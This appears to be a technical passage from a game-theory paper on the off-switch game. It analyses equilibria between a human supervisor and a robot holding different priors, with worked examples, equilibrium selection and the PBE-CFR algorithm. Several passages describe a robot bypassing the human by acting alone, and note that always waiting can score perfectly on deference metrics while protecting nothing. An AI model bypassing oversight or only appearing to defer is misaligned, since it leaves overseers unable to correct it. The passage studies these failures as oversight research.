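2. There is a sequence of strategies $\beta_R^1, \beta_R^2, \dots$ that approaches $\beta_R$, and in each of them R waits with positive probability after every observation. After each observation $o_H$ and a wait, H's belief is the limit, as $k$ grows, of

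$$\frac{P_H(s)\,P(o_H, o_R \mid s)\,\beta_R^k(\text{wait} \mid o_R)}{\sum_{s',\,o_R'} P_H(s')\,P(o_H, o_R' \mid s')\,\beta_R^k(\text{wait} \mid o_R')}.$$

3. Each player's strategy is sequentially rational under its own beliefs.

If R waits with positive probability when H sees $o_H$, Bayes' rule gives the limit. Otherwise, the limit depends on how likely R is to wait by mistake after each observation. The same sequence has to work for all of H's observations. In a one-round game, only H needs the sequence, because R moves first and never has to interpret an unexpected move. With several rounds or several human supervisors, all players would use the same sequence, each with its own prior.

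Battigalli's lecture supports this division. His minimal definition already gives each player its own prior. He says many theorists have wanted to add the assumption that players "update in the same way", so that their beliefs differ only because their information or priors differ.

Watson's framework shows where the common prior enters. He describes a player's belief at each information set as an *appraisal*, a probability distribution over complete plans for everyone in the game, including chance. Each player also has an appraisal before the game begins. Watson defines equilibrium by three requirements: all the initial appraisals are the same, later appraisals satisfy the modeller's chosen consistency condition, and every move is rational. The first requirement implies a common prior, because the initial appraisals include the probabilities of chance moves. For two priors, we require the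 initial appraisals to agree only about the strategies of H and R, and let each player use its own prior for chance. Plain consistency and rationality apply to one player's appraisals at a time, so they need no changes.

Merotto and Wolitzky offer a version of their definition for players with "heterogeneous beliefs", but it doesn't cover players with different priors. Each player has its own conditional probability system, so two players may interpret the same surprise differently. However, each system must assign every move the probability that the equilibrium strategies give it, starting from any position that the player considers possible. This requirement covers the first draw of the state, because Merotto and Wolitzky treat chance as a player with its own strategy. If H gives the good state a probability of 0.5 and R gives it 0.9, no single strategy for chance can match both. The definition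 would have to be amended so that each player's system uses that player's prior for chance moves and the shared strategies for all other moves. The amended definition would still allow the correlated mistakes that condition 2 excludes.

Bonanno's definition needs a similar change. He derives the plausibility ranking from individual beliefs using a common prior, but the ranking only records which histories are more plausible than others. If H and R consider the same states possible, they can share one ranking, and each can use its own prior to calculate the probabilities within a level.

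### How different priors bring back the always-acting robot

With a common prior and common mistakes, H can't make R act on both kinds of code by threatening to answer any wait with OFF, unless R is indifferent between acting and switching off on at least one kind. Write $p_{1L}$ for the prior probability of version 1.0 with legacy code, and similarly for the other states. Let $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_M$ be the relative probabilities of a mistaken wait on legacy and modern code. OFF is a best reply on both versions only if

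$$3p_{1L}\lambda_L - 5p_{1M}\lambda_M \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -p_{2L}\lambda_L + 5p_{2M}\lambda_M \le 0.$$

Adding these gives

$$\lambda_L(3p_{1L} - p_{2L}) + \lambda_M(5p_{2M} - 5p_{1M}) \le 0.$$

The first and second brackets are the contributions of legacy and modern code, respectively, to the expected payoff if R always runs the code. If R shares the prior and strictly gains from running either kind, both brackets are positive and the inequality fails. The same argument works with any number of observations, as long as every combination of H's and R's observations is possible.

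When the priors differ, H's brackets and R's brackets contain different numbers. Suppose that H and R disagree only about which code tends to come with version 1.0:

| | H's prior | R's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, legacy | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 1.0, modern | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 2.0, legacy | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2.0, modern | 0.30 | 0.30 |

R's prior is unchanged, so running legacy code is still worth 0.6 to it and running modern code is worth 1. Under H's prior, the brackets are 3 × 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.06 and 5 × 0.30 − 5 × 0.32 = −0.10, so she expects a small loss from either kind of code.

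Suppose that R is six times as likely to wait by mistake on legacy code as on modern code. On version 1.0, H's belief in legacy code after a wait is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.08}{6 \times 0.08 + 0.32} = 0.6,$$

which is below 5/8. On version 2.0, it is 6/7, or about 0.86, which is above 5/6. H plays OFF on both versions, and R strictly prefers to act. (Any ratio of mistakes between 5 and 6⅔ would do.) H's belief about the code again depends on the version, but now this comes from her prior, in which the two are related, and not from an assumption that R's mistakes depend on something it can't see. These beliefs also fail the odds-ratio test for a common prior, since H's odds ratio is 1/4 and R's is 1.

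The same two priors allow a better equilibrium, in which R runs legacy code at once and waits on modern code. When R waits, H knows the code is modern and plays ON only for version 2.0. This equilibrium is worth 1.8 instead of 0.8 under R's prior, and −0.06 + 0.30 × 5 = 1.44 instead of −0.16 under H's. So even a strict definition can leave several equilibria, including one that both players consider worse than another.

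### Why an equilibrium exists

Kojevnikov and Song's existence theorem doesn't establish that a two-prior PBE exists, because their Bayesian equilibrium allows H to plan anything after a wait if R never waits in equilibrium. But existence has a short proof using the payoff conversion, which gives R the prior $P_H$ and multiplies R's payoffs in each state by $w(s) = P_R(s)/P_H(s)$.

If a game has finitely many states, observations and moves, and both priors give every state positive probability, the conversion produces an ordinary finite game with a common prior and different payoffs for R. Kreps and Wilson proved that every such game has a sequential equilibrium, possibly one in which players randomise. To return to the original game, we keep the equilibrium strategies and H's beliefs, restore R's original payoffs, and let R form its beliefs from $P_R$.

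H has the same prior and payoffs in both games, and the sequence of mistakes that supported her beliefs in the converted game meets condition 2. R's beliefs now meet condition 1, and its best moves after each observation are the same in both games. Condition 3 therefore holds for both players, and the assessment is a two-prior PBE.

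## Solving a game in which waiting tells the human something

Once we know that a two-prior PBE exists, we still have to work out what the players do in it. This was easy in the example with the 80% signal, because R had nothing to reveal and we could calculate H's reply first. When R has private information, H's best reply depends on which observations make R wait, and whether R waits depends on her reply.

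### A procedure for working by hand

The usual way out of this circle is to guess R's behaviour and check the guess. Muñoz-García (2017), in *From Bayesian Nash Equilibrium (BNE) to Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium (PBE)*, teaches a five-step version, which he first published in *A systematic procedure for finding Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games* (2012). Adapted to the off-switch game with two priors, the steps are:

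1. Guess the observations on which R waits.
2. For each of H's observations, work out her belief after a wait, using Bayes' rule and her own prior.
3. Find her best reply to a wait at each observation.
4. Given those replies, find R's best move after each of its observations, using R's own beliefs.
5. Keep the guess if R would wait on exactly the observations guessed in step 1. Otherwise discard it.

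In Muñoz-García's example, a central bank that is either strong or weak on inflation announces high or low inflation, and a labour union then makes its wage demand. One of his four guesses is that a strong bank announces high inflation and a weak one announces low, which would let the union recognise a weak bank. The weak bank would then get 0 but could get 150 by announcing high inflation instead, so he discards this guess. He keeps two of the other three.

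Unlike his union, H has private information, so step 2 here needs a separate calculation for each of her observations. In this game, unlike in Benavoli and colleagues' signalling game, R is the sender and its message is the decision to wait.

### Four guesses for the File Deletion Game

In the File Deletion Game, H sees the version and R sees the code. With legacy code, the payoff is +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. With modern code, it is −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Let $r$ now stand for R's probability of version 1.0 and $h$ for H's probability of legacy code, both strictly between 0 and 1. Each player thinks the code is independent of the version. Garber and colleagues solved the game only when both players share the even prior, so the two-prior solution below is a new calculation.

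As in the previous section, H's belief in legacy code after a wait, $p$, is the same on both versions, and she allows the code on version 1.0 when $p$ is above 5/8 and on version 2.0 when $p$ is below 5/6. She therefore never stops the code on both, and R has only three possible replies to consider:

| | R's payoff on legacy code | R's payoff on modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, if H allows only on 2.0 | $-(1-r)$ | $5(1-r)$ |
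| Wait, if H allows only on 1.0 | $3r$ | $-5r$ |
| Wait, if H always allows | $4r-1$ | $5-10r$ |
| Act at once | $4r-1$ | $5-10r$ |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

**R waits only on modern code.** If R waits, H infers that the code is modern, so $p = 0$ and she allows it to run only on version 2.0. With modern code, waiting is worth $5(1-r)$ to R, which is $5r$ more than acting and also better than switching off, so R waits. With legacy code, waiting would lose $1-r$, because H would mistake the code for modern and allow it to run on the wrong version. R therefore runs legacy code at once if $r$ is above 1/4 and switches itself off if $r$ is below 1/4. The guess holds for every $r$ and $h$.

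**R waits only on legacy code.** Now $p = 1$, and H allows the code only on version 1.0. With legacy code, waiting is worth $3r$ to R, which is $1-r$ more than acting. With modern code, waiting would lose $5r$, so R acts at once if $r$ is below 1/2 and switches itself off if $r$ is above 1/2. This guess also passes for every $r$ and $h$.

**R always waits.** H learns nothing from a wait, so $p = h$. If $h$ is below 5/8, she allows the code only on version 2.0, and R would rather switch itself off than wait when it has legacy code. If $h$ is above 5/6, she allows the code only on version 1.0, and R would rather switch itself off than wait when it has modern code. The guess can therefore be right only if $h$ lies between 5/8 and 5/6, where she always allows the code. Waiting is then as good as acting, and it's at least as good as switching off if $4r - 1 \ge 0$ and $5 - 10r \ge 0$, so $r$ must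 lie between 1/4 and 1/2.

The fourth guess, that R never waits, can be an equilibrium only if H would have allowed everything, as the previous section showed for $r = 0.4$. The table lists the other three guesses.

| Equilibrium | R on legacy code | R on modern code | H allows | Exists for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait-on-modern | act if $r > 1/4$, otherwise switch off | wait | only on 2.0 | all $r$ and $h$ |
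| Wait-on-legacy | wait | act if $r < 1/2$, otherwise switch off | only on 1.0 | all $r$ and $h$ |
| Always-wait | wait | wait | always | $r$ from 1/4 to 1/2, $h$ from 5/8 to 5/6 |

Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, calls an equilibrium *separating* if each type of sender makes a different move, *pooling* if they all make the same one, and *semi-separating* otherwise. Wait-on-modern and wait-on-legacy are separating, and always-wait is pooling. There are also semi-separating equilibria, but they produce no new outcomes. For example, let $r = 0.4$ and $h = 0.5$, and suppose R always waits on legacy code but waits on modern code only a third of the time and acts the rest of the time. After a wait, H's probability that the code is legacy is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/3) = 0.75, so she always allows it, and R has no reason to change. The code runs in every state, as it does in always-wait.

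Wolitzky describes several refinements that restrict off-path beliefs, such as Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion, but they can't rule out either wait-on-modern or wait-on-legacy. In both equilibria R waits with positive probability whichever version H has, so none of her beliefs are off-path.

### Why H's prior drops out

In wait-on-modern, H's belief in legacy code after a wait is

$$\frac{h \times 0}{h \times 0 + (1-h) \times 1} = 0,$$

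whatever her prior was, provided that she didn't rule out modern code from the start. In wait-on-legacy the corresponding fraction is $h/h = 1$. H and R can disagree as much as they like about how common legacy code is, because H knows which kind she is dealing with by the time she has to decide.

*Quadratic Signaling with Prior Mismatch at an Encoder and Decoder* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a sender who observes a quantity and a receiver who estimates it. Both want the estimate to be accurate, but they have different priors. If messages are free and arrive intact, and the priors agree about which events have probability zero, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reports the exact value and the receiver believes it.

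The result depends on R's message revealing the type of code without error. Suppose that R misidentifies the code 10% of the time and waits when it looks modern. After a wait, H's odds of legacy code are then one ninth of her prior odds, instead of zero. She stops the code on version 1.0 only if these odds are below 5 to 3, which requires her prior odds to be below 15, or $h$ to be below 15/16. If $h$ is 0.95, she would still give legacy code a probability of about 0.68 after a wait and would allow the code on both versions, so wait-on-modern would no longer be an equilibrium. If R instead waits when the code looks legacy, $h$ must be above 5/14 for H to give the reply that wait-on-legacy needs.

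*Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game* (Sarıtas, Gezici and Yüksel, 2019) studies a noisy channel of this kind, where the sender chooses a signal for each of two hypotheses and the receiver guesses which hypothesis is true. An equilibrium in which the signals carry information almost always exists when the sender and receiver share priors and costs, but it may not exist when their priors differ.

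### Constant waiting without protection

Under always-wait, H allows the code whatever she sees, so it runs in every state, as it would if R had no off switch. She allows modern code on version 1.0, even though it crashes the computer, because she can't tell it from legacy code and thinks legacy code is more likely. A safety team that measured how often R deferred to H would still give always-wait a perfect score.

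Suppose both players give version 1.0 a probability of 0.4 and legacy code a probability of 0.7. Always-wait is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72, wait-on-modern is worth 1.32, and wait-on-legacy is worth 1.14. R asks less often in the last two, but because it waits on only one kind of code, H can infer the kind when it waits. Her answer then depends on the version, which only she knows.

### The same payoffs but opposite preferences

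Now let both players give version 1.0 a probability of 0.4, while H gives legacy code 0.5 and R gives it 0.9. These beliefs pass the odds-ratio test, and the common prior that fits them is H's, so the equilibria are the same as if both players held H's prior.

They still rank the equilibria differently. With $r = 0.4$, R acts on the kind of code it doesn't ask about, and the average payoffs for each kind are:

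| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Wait-on-modern | 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |
| Wait-on-legacy | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 |

H and R agree on all four numbers, but they weight the columns differently:

| | Value under H's prior | Value under R's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Wait-on-modern | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.84 |
| Wait-on-legacy | 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1 | 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.18 |

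H's knowledge of the version can improve the decision about only one kind of code, and each player wants to use it where they expect it to matter most. R expects nearly all the code to be legacy, so it would rather ask about legacy code and risk a crash by running modern code on version 1.0. R gives that crash a probability of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, whereas H gives it 0.2. By R's estimate, it would wait 90% of the time in its preferred equilibrium and only 10% in H's, so R here wants to defer more often than H wants it to.

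If a player assigns probability $\ell$ to legacy code, wait-on-modern is worth $3 - 2.4\ell$ and wait-on-legacy is worth $1 + 0.2\ell$. Wait-on-modern is worth more when $\ell$ is below 10/13, or about 0.77. H and R therefore have opposite preferences when their probabilities are on opposite sides of this threshold.

No other pair of strategies would satisfy both. If H allowed everything or nothing, R's best moves would yield 0.8 under H's prior and 0.64 under R's. Wait-on-modern is therefore the only optimal pair under H's prior, and wait-on-legacy is the only one under R's. A modeller who found that a common prior fits and looked for the optimal pair under it would find the pair H prefers without noticing that R prefers a different one.

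The sender's prior has a similar role in another of Kazıklı and colleagues' models, where the message passes through noise and the sender's loss includes a penalty for the power it uses. They find that the sender's prior has no effect on either player's equilibrium strategy, because the sender sees the true value and chooses the best message for it. The prior affects only the loss the sender expects. For example, suppose the noise and both players' priors have variance 1, and the penalty is 0.25 per unit of power. If the priors have the same mean, the sender expects a loss of 0.75. If the means are 1 apart, the sender expects 1.25, although both players use the same strategies as before and the receiver still expects 0.5.

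When Kazıklı and colleagues limit the sender's average power instead of imposing a penalty for using power, the sender's prior affects its strategy again, because the sender needs it to calculate the average. A limit on how often R may consult H would have the same effect. If R could wait in at most 20% of cases by its own estimate, it couldn't follow wait-on-legacy.

### Two conventions and no shared favourite

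Wait-on-modern and wait-on-legacy are *conventions*, which Fukushima and Puphal (2026) describe in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. The players have to follow the same convention. The table shows their expected payoffs if they don't, with H's first and R's second.

| | H allows only on 2.0 | H allows only on 1.0 |
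|---|---|---|
| R waits on modern code | 1.8, 0.84 | −0.7, 0.34 |
| R waits on legacy code | 0.2, −0.44 | 1.1, 1.18 |

If each player insists on its favourite convention, they end up in the bottom left cell, and if each gives way, they end up in the top right. Both players consider these cells worse than either convention.

This is the *equilibrium selection* problem. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't predict which of several will occur, and that players need strong shared assumptions about what stands out to settle on the same one. In a game with a common payoff and a common prior, the optimal pair of strategies is an obvious candidate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) proves that this pair is always a Nash equilibrium, although other equilibria can be worse by any amount. If H and R both gave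 legacy code a probability of 0.5, they could both aim for wait-on-modern. With their actual priors, they disagree about which equilibrium is best, so they would aim for different ones if each chose the best.

Another criterion, risk dominance, favours the equilibrium that is safer when a player is unsure what the other will do. Suppose each player thinks the other is equally likely to follow either convention. H then expects 1.0 from allowing only on version 2.0 and 0.2 from allowing only on version 1.0. R expects 0.59 from waiting on modern code and 0.37 from waiting on legacy code. Wait-on-modern is therefore the safer convention for both players, even though R prefers the other one.

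But R can also avoid the question by running all the code itself, which is worth 0.64 under its prior, slightly more than 0.59. Let $x$ be R's probability that H allows only on 2.0. With modern code, waiting is worth $3x - 2(1-x) = 5x - 2$, which beats acting only if $x$ is above 3/5. With legacy code, it is worth $1.2(1-x) - 0.6x = 1.2 - 1.8x$, which beats acting only if $x$ is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 3/5, R doesn't consult H because it doesn't know how she would interpret a wait. R's prior for legacy code doesn't appear in these conditions, so this can happen even if the players agree about everything except the convention.

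Current AI systems have trouble with a similar choice. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can either signal by turning a light on or off, which loses nothing, or give up 5 to show Bob the animal. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" work equally well, so if Alice and Bob are strangers, she should show him the animal and secure a certain 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the choice of signal was arbitrary but used "on" for cat anyway, while GPT-5.2 treated "on means dog" as the natural reading. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average.

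Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy didn't fix this. GPT-5.2 had paid to show the animal in about 75% of trials, but now did so in about 5% and always turned the light on, so the light gave its partner no information. Newer models weren't reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving every model the same written principles for coordination did help, and they then consistently took the safe option. In the File Deletion Game, the option that doesn't depend on a convention is for R to act alone, so a robot that learned this kind of caution would bypass H.

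If H infers nothing from a wait, her prior can help determine which convention the players reach, even though both conventions are equilibria whatever her prior is. Garber and colleagues model such a human, and cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead. At $h = 0.5$, she allows the code only on 2.0, and R's best reply is to wait on modern code only, which produces wait-on-modern. If $h$ were above 5/6, she would allow it only on 1.0, and R's best reply would lead to wait-on-legacy.

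People can also teach one another conventions. Fukushima and Puphal studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other limited hints, using records from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions. They calculated how often each play should fail if players took hints literally. People failed 26 percentage points less often than this. Agents trained to take hints literally failed under 2 points less often, and the agents that relied most on conventions failed 22 points less often. Most of the remaining human advantage came from hints that pointed to a card other than the one they described, a convention that none of the agents had learned. If H brings conventions like this to a shutdown game, R may not understand them.

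### Agreeing on a convention or on a prior

If R's designers can commit it to a strategy and announce that strategy to H, they can choose the convention. Designers who use R's prior would choose wait-on-legacy. If H could commit first to a rule for answering waits, she would choose wait-on-modern. Commitment can make small differences between priors important. If R's probability for legacy code rises from 0.76 to 0.78, its designers switch conventions for a gain of less than 0.03 under R's prior, and H's expected payoff falls from 1.8 to 1.1. Sarıtas and colleagues likewise find that equilibria in their game are robust to small changes in priors if the players choose simultaneously, but not if the sender commits first.

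The players could instead try to agree on a prior, which is the *prior selection* problem. For example, R's designers could set its probability for legacy code to 0.5. Both players would then rank wait-on-modern first, but wait-on-legacy would still be an equilibrium, so they could still fail to coordinate. Changing this part of R's prior wouldn't change what R does under either convention, because R sees the code before it moves. In the example with the 80% signal, by contrast, there was no convention to choose, and R's prior directly determined whether it waited.

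The players only need to agree on a convention. Once both know that a wait means "modern code", neither gains by departing from that rule, however much they disagree about how common modern code is. They must agree before making their observations, because what they see can change which convention they prefer. On version 1.0, H expects 1.5 from wait-on-modern and −1 from wait-on-legacy, but on version 2.0 she expects 2 and 2.5 respectively. R could therefore learn something about her version from a proposal she made after seeing it.

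By their own estimates, R loses 0.34 and H loses 0.70 under the other's preferred convention. If they chose by tossing a coin that both can see, H would have an expected payoff of 1.45 and R 1.01, which is better for both than failing to coordinate. If the players are right about the version, wait-on-modern actually earns more than the other convention as long as less than 10/13 of the code that R receives is legacy.

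## Computing equilibria in larger games

In the File Deletion Game, R sees only two kinds of code, so there were only four guesses to check about which kinds make R wait. If R had twenty possible observations, there would be more than a million. Checking that many requires a computer, and some of the standard methods lose their guarantees when H and R have different priors.

### Listing every pair of strategies

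A pure strategy fixes one move for each observation. If R has $m$ possible observations and H has $n$, then R has $3^m$ pure strategies and H has $2^n$, which makes $3^m \times 2^n$ pairs. The File Deletion Game has 9 × 4 = 36 pairs. With ten observations each there are about 60 million, and with twenty each about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$.

A program can test any pair using two tables, one for each player $i$:

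$$d_i(o_H, o_R) = \sum_s P_i(s)\,P(o_H, o_R \mid s)\,[u_a(s) - u_o(s)].$$

Each entry is the amount that letting the action go ahead at those two observations adds to player $i$'s expected payoff. To value R's moves after $o_R$, count switching off as 0. Acting is then worth the sum of $d_R(o_H, o_R)$ over all of H's observations, and waiting is worth the same sum over only those observations on which she plays ON. After a wait, H plays ON at $o_H$ if $d_H(o_H, o_R)$, summed over the observations on which R waits, is positive. (These sums leave out division by the probability of the player's information set, which doesn't affect which move is best.)

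The program doesn't have to test every pair. Once it fixes H's strategy, it can find R's best move for each observation separately. It therefore goes through H's $2^n$ strategies, works out R's best replies to each, and checks whether H would keep to hers. Suppose R's probability for version 1.0 is 0.4 and H's for legacy code is 0.5. R is playing a best reply in seven of the 36 pairs. In four of those, H always allows the code, which makes R indifferent between acting and waiting. H would keep to her strategy in three of the seven: wait-on-modern, wait-on-legacy, and a pair in which R always acts and H would have allowed everything.

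If R has fewer observations than H, it is quicker to go through the $2^m$ sets on which R might wait. With three observations, R has only eight such sets, even if H has a thousand.

### A game with no pure equilibrium

With a common payoff and a common prior, a search through pure strategies always finds an equilibrium. Garber and colleagues prove that every optimal strategy pair that involves randomising is a mixture of optimal pure pairs. A player who randomises in an optimal pair must be indifferent between the moves they mix, so they can pick one without lowering the payoff.

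Different priors can remove every pure equilibrium, as in this example. R has code labelled A or B and sees the label. H sees whether the computer runs version 1, 2 or 3. The three versions are equally likely whatever the label. If the labels are right, A fits version 1 and B fits version 2. If somebody swapped them, A fits version 2 and B fits version 1. Code that fits earns 10, the wrong code on version 1 or 2 loses 5, and any code on version 3 loses 10. R is 90% sure that the labels are right, while H is 90% sure that somebody swapped them. H also expects 80% of the code to carry label A.

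R therefore values running A on version 1 at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, and on version 2 at 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. The other values follow in the same way:

| | R's value, A | R's value, B | H's value, A | H's value, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 8.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 8.5 |
| Version 2 | −3.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | −3.5 |
| Version 3 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

R never runs code at once, because it would expect (8.5 − 3.5 − 10)/3, or about −1.7. H never allows code on version 3. That leaves four guesses about when R waits:

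- If R waits on both labels, H expects 0.8 × (−3.5) + 0.2 × 8.5 = −1.1 from ON on version 1 and 6.1 on version 2. She allows the code only on version 2, so R would rather switch itself off when it has A.
- If R waits only on A, H again allows the code only on version 2, and R would rather switch itself off.
- If R waits only on B, H allows the code only on version 1, and R would rather switch itself off.
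- If R never waits, H would still allow the code on version 1, version 2 or both, whatever she believed about the label. R would then gain by waiting on at least one label.

In the only equilibrium, both players randomise. R always waits on B, and on A it waits with probability 17/28 and otherwise switches itself off. After a wait, H's probability for A is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 17/28}{0.8 \times 17/28 + 0.2} = \frac{17}{24},$$

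which makes ON worth exactly 0 to her on version 1. She plays ON there with probability 7/17, and always on version 2. Waiting on A is then worth (7/17 × 8.5 − 3.5)/3 = 0 to R, the same as switching off.

Some programs search for an equilibrium by having the players take turns switching to a best reply. With a common payoff and a common prior, every switch that helps one player raises the payoff for both, so the search must stop. In the label game, the search never stops. R waits on B, H responds by allowing only version 1, R switches to waiting on A, H switches to allowing only version 2, and R goes back to waiting on B.

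### How hard the search is

Garber and colleagues prove that finding an optimal pair is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their proof turns a known hard problem, MAX-CUT, into an off-switch game. MAX-CUT is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

In the game, H sees one of the network's $n$ points and R sees one, with every combination equally likely. The action pays $n^2$ if a link joins the two points, $-n^4$ if they are the same point, and 0 otherwise. The penalty is so large that R never acts alone, and H never plays ON at a point where R waits. The points where R waits and the points where H plays ON therefore form two separate groups. The expected payoff is the number of links between these groups, so the best pair of strategies solves MAX-CUT. In a triangle, for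 example, R can wait at one point while H plays ON at the other two. Two of the nine combinations then pay 9 each, for an expected payoff of 2, which is the number of links in the triangle's largest cut.

The theorem concerns the best pair, but a modeller may need only some equilibrium. With a common prior, the modeller can find one by having the players take turns switching to a best reply, though it may be a poor one. However, an optimal pair in the MAX-CUT game is also an equilibrium, and a common prior is a special case of two priors, so deciding whether a two-prior game has an equilibrium worth at least $k$ to H is also NP-hard. A safety team that wants the best equilibrium for H can't expect a fast method that works for every game.

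The problem becomes easy if H infers nothing from a wait. Garber and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that computes H's choice from her own observation, then R's best reply. It also works with two priors if the first step uses H's prior and the second uses R's.

### Learning by regret

When the lists are too long, a program can instead let the players learn by repeated adjustment. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) does this by keeping a running total, for every move at every information set, of how much better that move would have done than the strategy in use. This total is the move's regret. In the next round, the player chooses moves in proportion to their positive regrets. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, adapted CFR to find perfect Bayesian equilibria in Bonanno's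 sense. Their algorithm, PBE-CFR, works as follows:

1. Give every move at an information set the same probability, and do the same for every situation that the player might be in.
2. Go through the game tree and calculate what each move is worth in each situation.
3. At each information set, average these values using the player's beliefs, and add the differences from the current strategy's value to the regrets.
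4. Set the next round's strategies in proportion to the positive regrets.
5. Update the beliefs. If the new strategies reach an information set, use Bayes' rule. If they don't, rank its situations by plausibility and divide the probability equally among the most plausible.
6. After the last round, average the strategies over all rounds and compute the beliefs once more.

Ordinary CFR weights each regret by the probability that chance and the other players lead to the information set. If they never lead there, regrets there get zero weight, and the player can plan anything. PBE-CFR drops this weight, so H has to learn a sensible response to waiting even while R isn't waiting.

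A trace of the File Deletion Game illustrates the steps, using the same beliefs as before (R assigns probability 0.4 to version 1.0, and H assigns 0.5 to legacy code). The trace updates everything at the end of each round.

| Round | R on legacy code | R on modern code | H's belief in legacy code after a wait | H allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | each move 1/3 | each move 1/3 | 0.5 | half the time |
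| 2 | act | act | 0.5 | only on 2.0 |
| 3 | act | wait 0.8, act 0.2 | 0 | only on 2.0 |
| 4 | act | wait | 0 | only on 2.0 |

In round 1, acting on modern code is worth 1, waiting 0.5 and switching off 0, while R's strategy averages 0.5. Only acting has a positive regret (0.5), so R acts in round 2. By then H has learned to stop the code on version 1.0, which makes waiting on modern code worth 3, or 2 more than acting. The total regrets are now 2 for waiting and 0.5 for acting, so in round 3 R waits with probability 0.8 and acts with probability 0.2. After round 3 only waiting has a positive regret, and the players stay at wait-on-modern.

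Step 1 assigns equal beliefs regardless of H's prior. If she gave legacy code a probability of 0.9, PBE-CFR would still start her at 0.5 and go through the same four rounds. Starting her at 0.9 instead leads the players to wait-on-legacy in round 7. Both conventions are equilibria whatever her prior is, so the software's default starting beliefs would determine which one the players reach.

### What Konicki and colleagues proved and measured

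Konicki and colleagues prove that PBE-CFR converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. After $T$ rounds, the regret at an information set with $|A|$ moves is at most $\Delta|A|/\sqrt{T}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the player's highest and lowest payoffs. With payoffs from −5 to 5 and three moves, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 takes $(10 \times 3/0.1)^2$ = 90,000 rounds. The running time is proportional to the number of rounds and the size of the tree, and grows at most with the square of the largest number of moves at any information set.

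One step of the proof relies on the assumption that the regret of the averaged strategy is no larger than the average regret over the rounds. This can fail because H's belief under the averaged strategy need not equal the average of her beliefs over the rounds. Suppose that in half the rounds R always waits on legacy code and never on modern code, and in the rest it waits on modern code 10% of the time and never on legacy code. With an even prior, H's belief in legacy code when R waits is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. On version 1.0, ON is then worth 3 and −5 respectively, an average of −1, so she has no regret about always playing OFF. But the averaged strategy waits on legacy code 50% of the time and on modern code 5%, which gives her a belief of 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. ON is then worth about 2.3, so playing OFF is a mistake. The output is therefore worth checking even where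 the theorem applies.

The theorem doesn't cover shutdown games with a common payoff, so the experiments matter more for those games. Konicki and colleagues tested PBE-CFR on about 2,000 general-sum games, derived from a card game with several rounds and random payoffs. In each round, chance draws an outcome that neither player sees, the first player moves, and the second player sees that move before replying. For each solution, they recorded the largest regret at any information set, then averaged this over the games. The payoffs were around 10 in size.

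| Rounds of PBE-CFR | Smaller version (about 1,200 games) | Larger version (about 800 games) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

These errors are about a thousandth of the payoffs, but they level off. Ten times as many rounds reduced the average error by 30% in the smaller version and 15% in the larger, whereas an error proportional to the theoretical bound would have fallen by 68%. A few games could also have errors much larger than the average. PBE-CFR usually took longer than ordinary CFR, but its running times were of the same order of magnitude.

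Konicki and colleagues also used PBE-CFR inside a program that builds a simplified model of a large game by repeatedly solving the model and adding good replies to it. In a variant of the card game, this mostly gave better models than ordinary CFR. In a bargaining game, neither method was clearly better, which they attribute to little information staying hidden after the opening moves.

Their paper includes three routines for verifying a solution. The first searches for a better move at each information set, the second checks the beliefs against Bayes' rule, and the third tries to construct a plausibility ranking that fits. As written, the first two require exact results, so a modeller who applies them to a numerical solution has to add a tolerance.

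### PBE-CFR with two priors

PBE-CFR uses one set of chance-move probabilities for both players. A two-prior version needs two sets, because it has to average H's payoffs over chance moves with $P_H$ and R's with $P_R$. It also has to calculate the probability of reaching each situation under each prior, so that Bayes' rule gives each player beliefs based on its own prior. The players can still share one plausibility ranking if they consider the same states possible.

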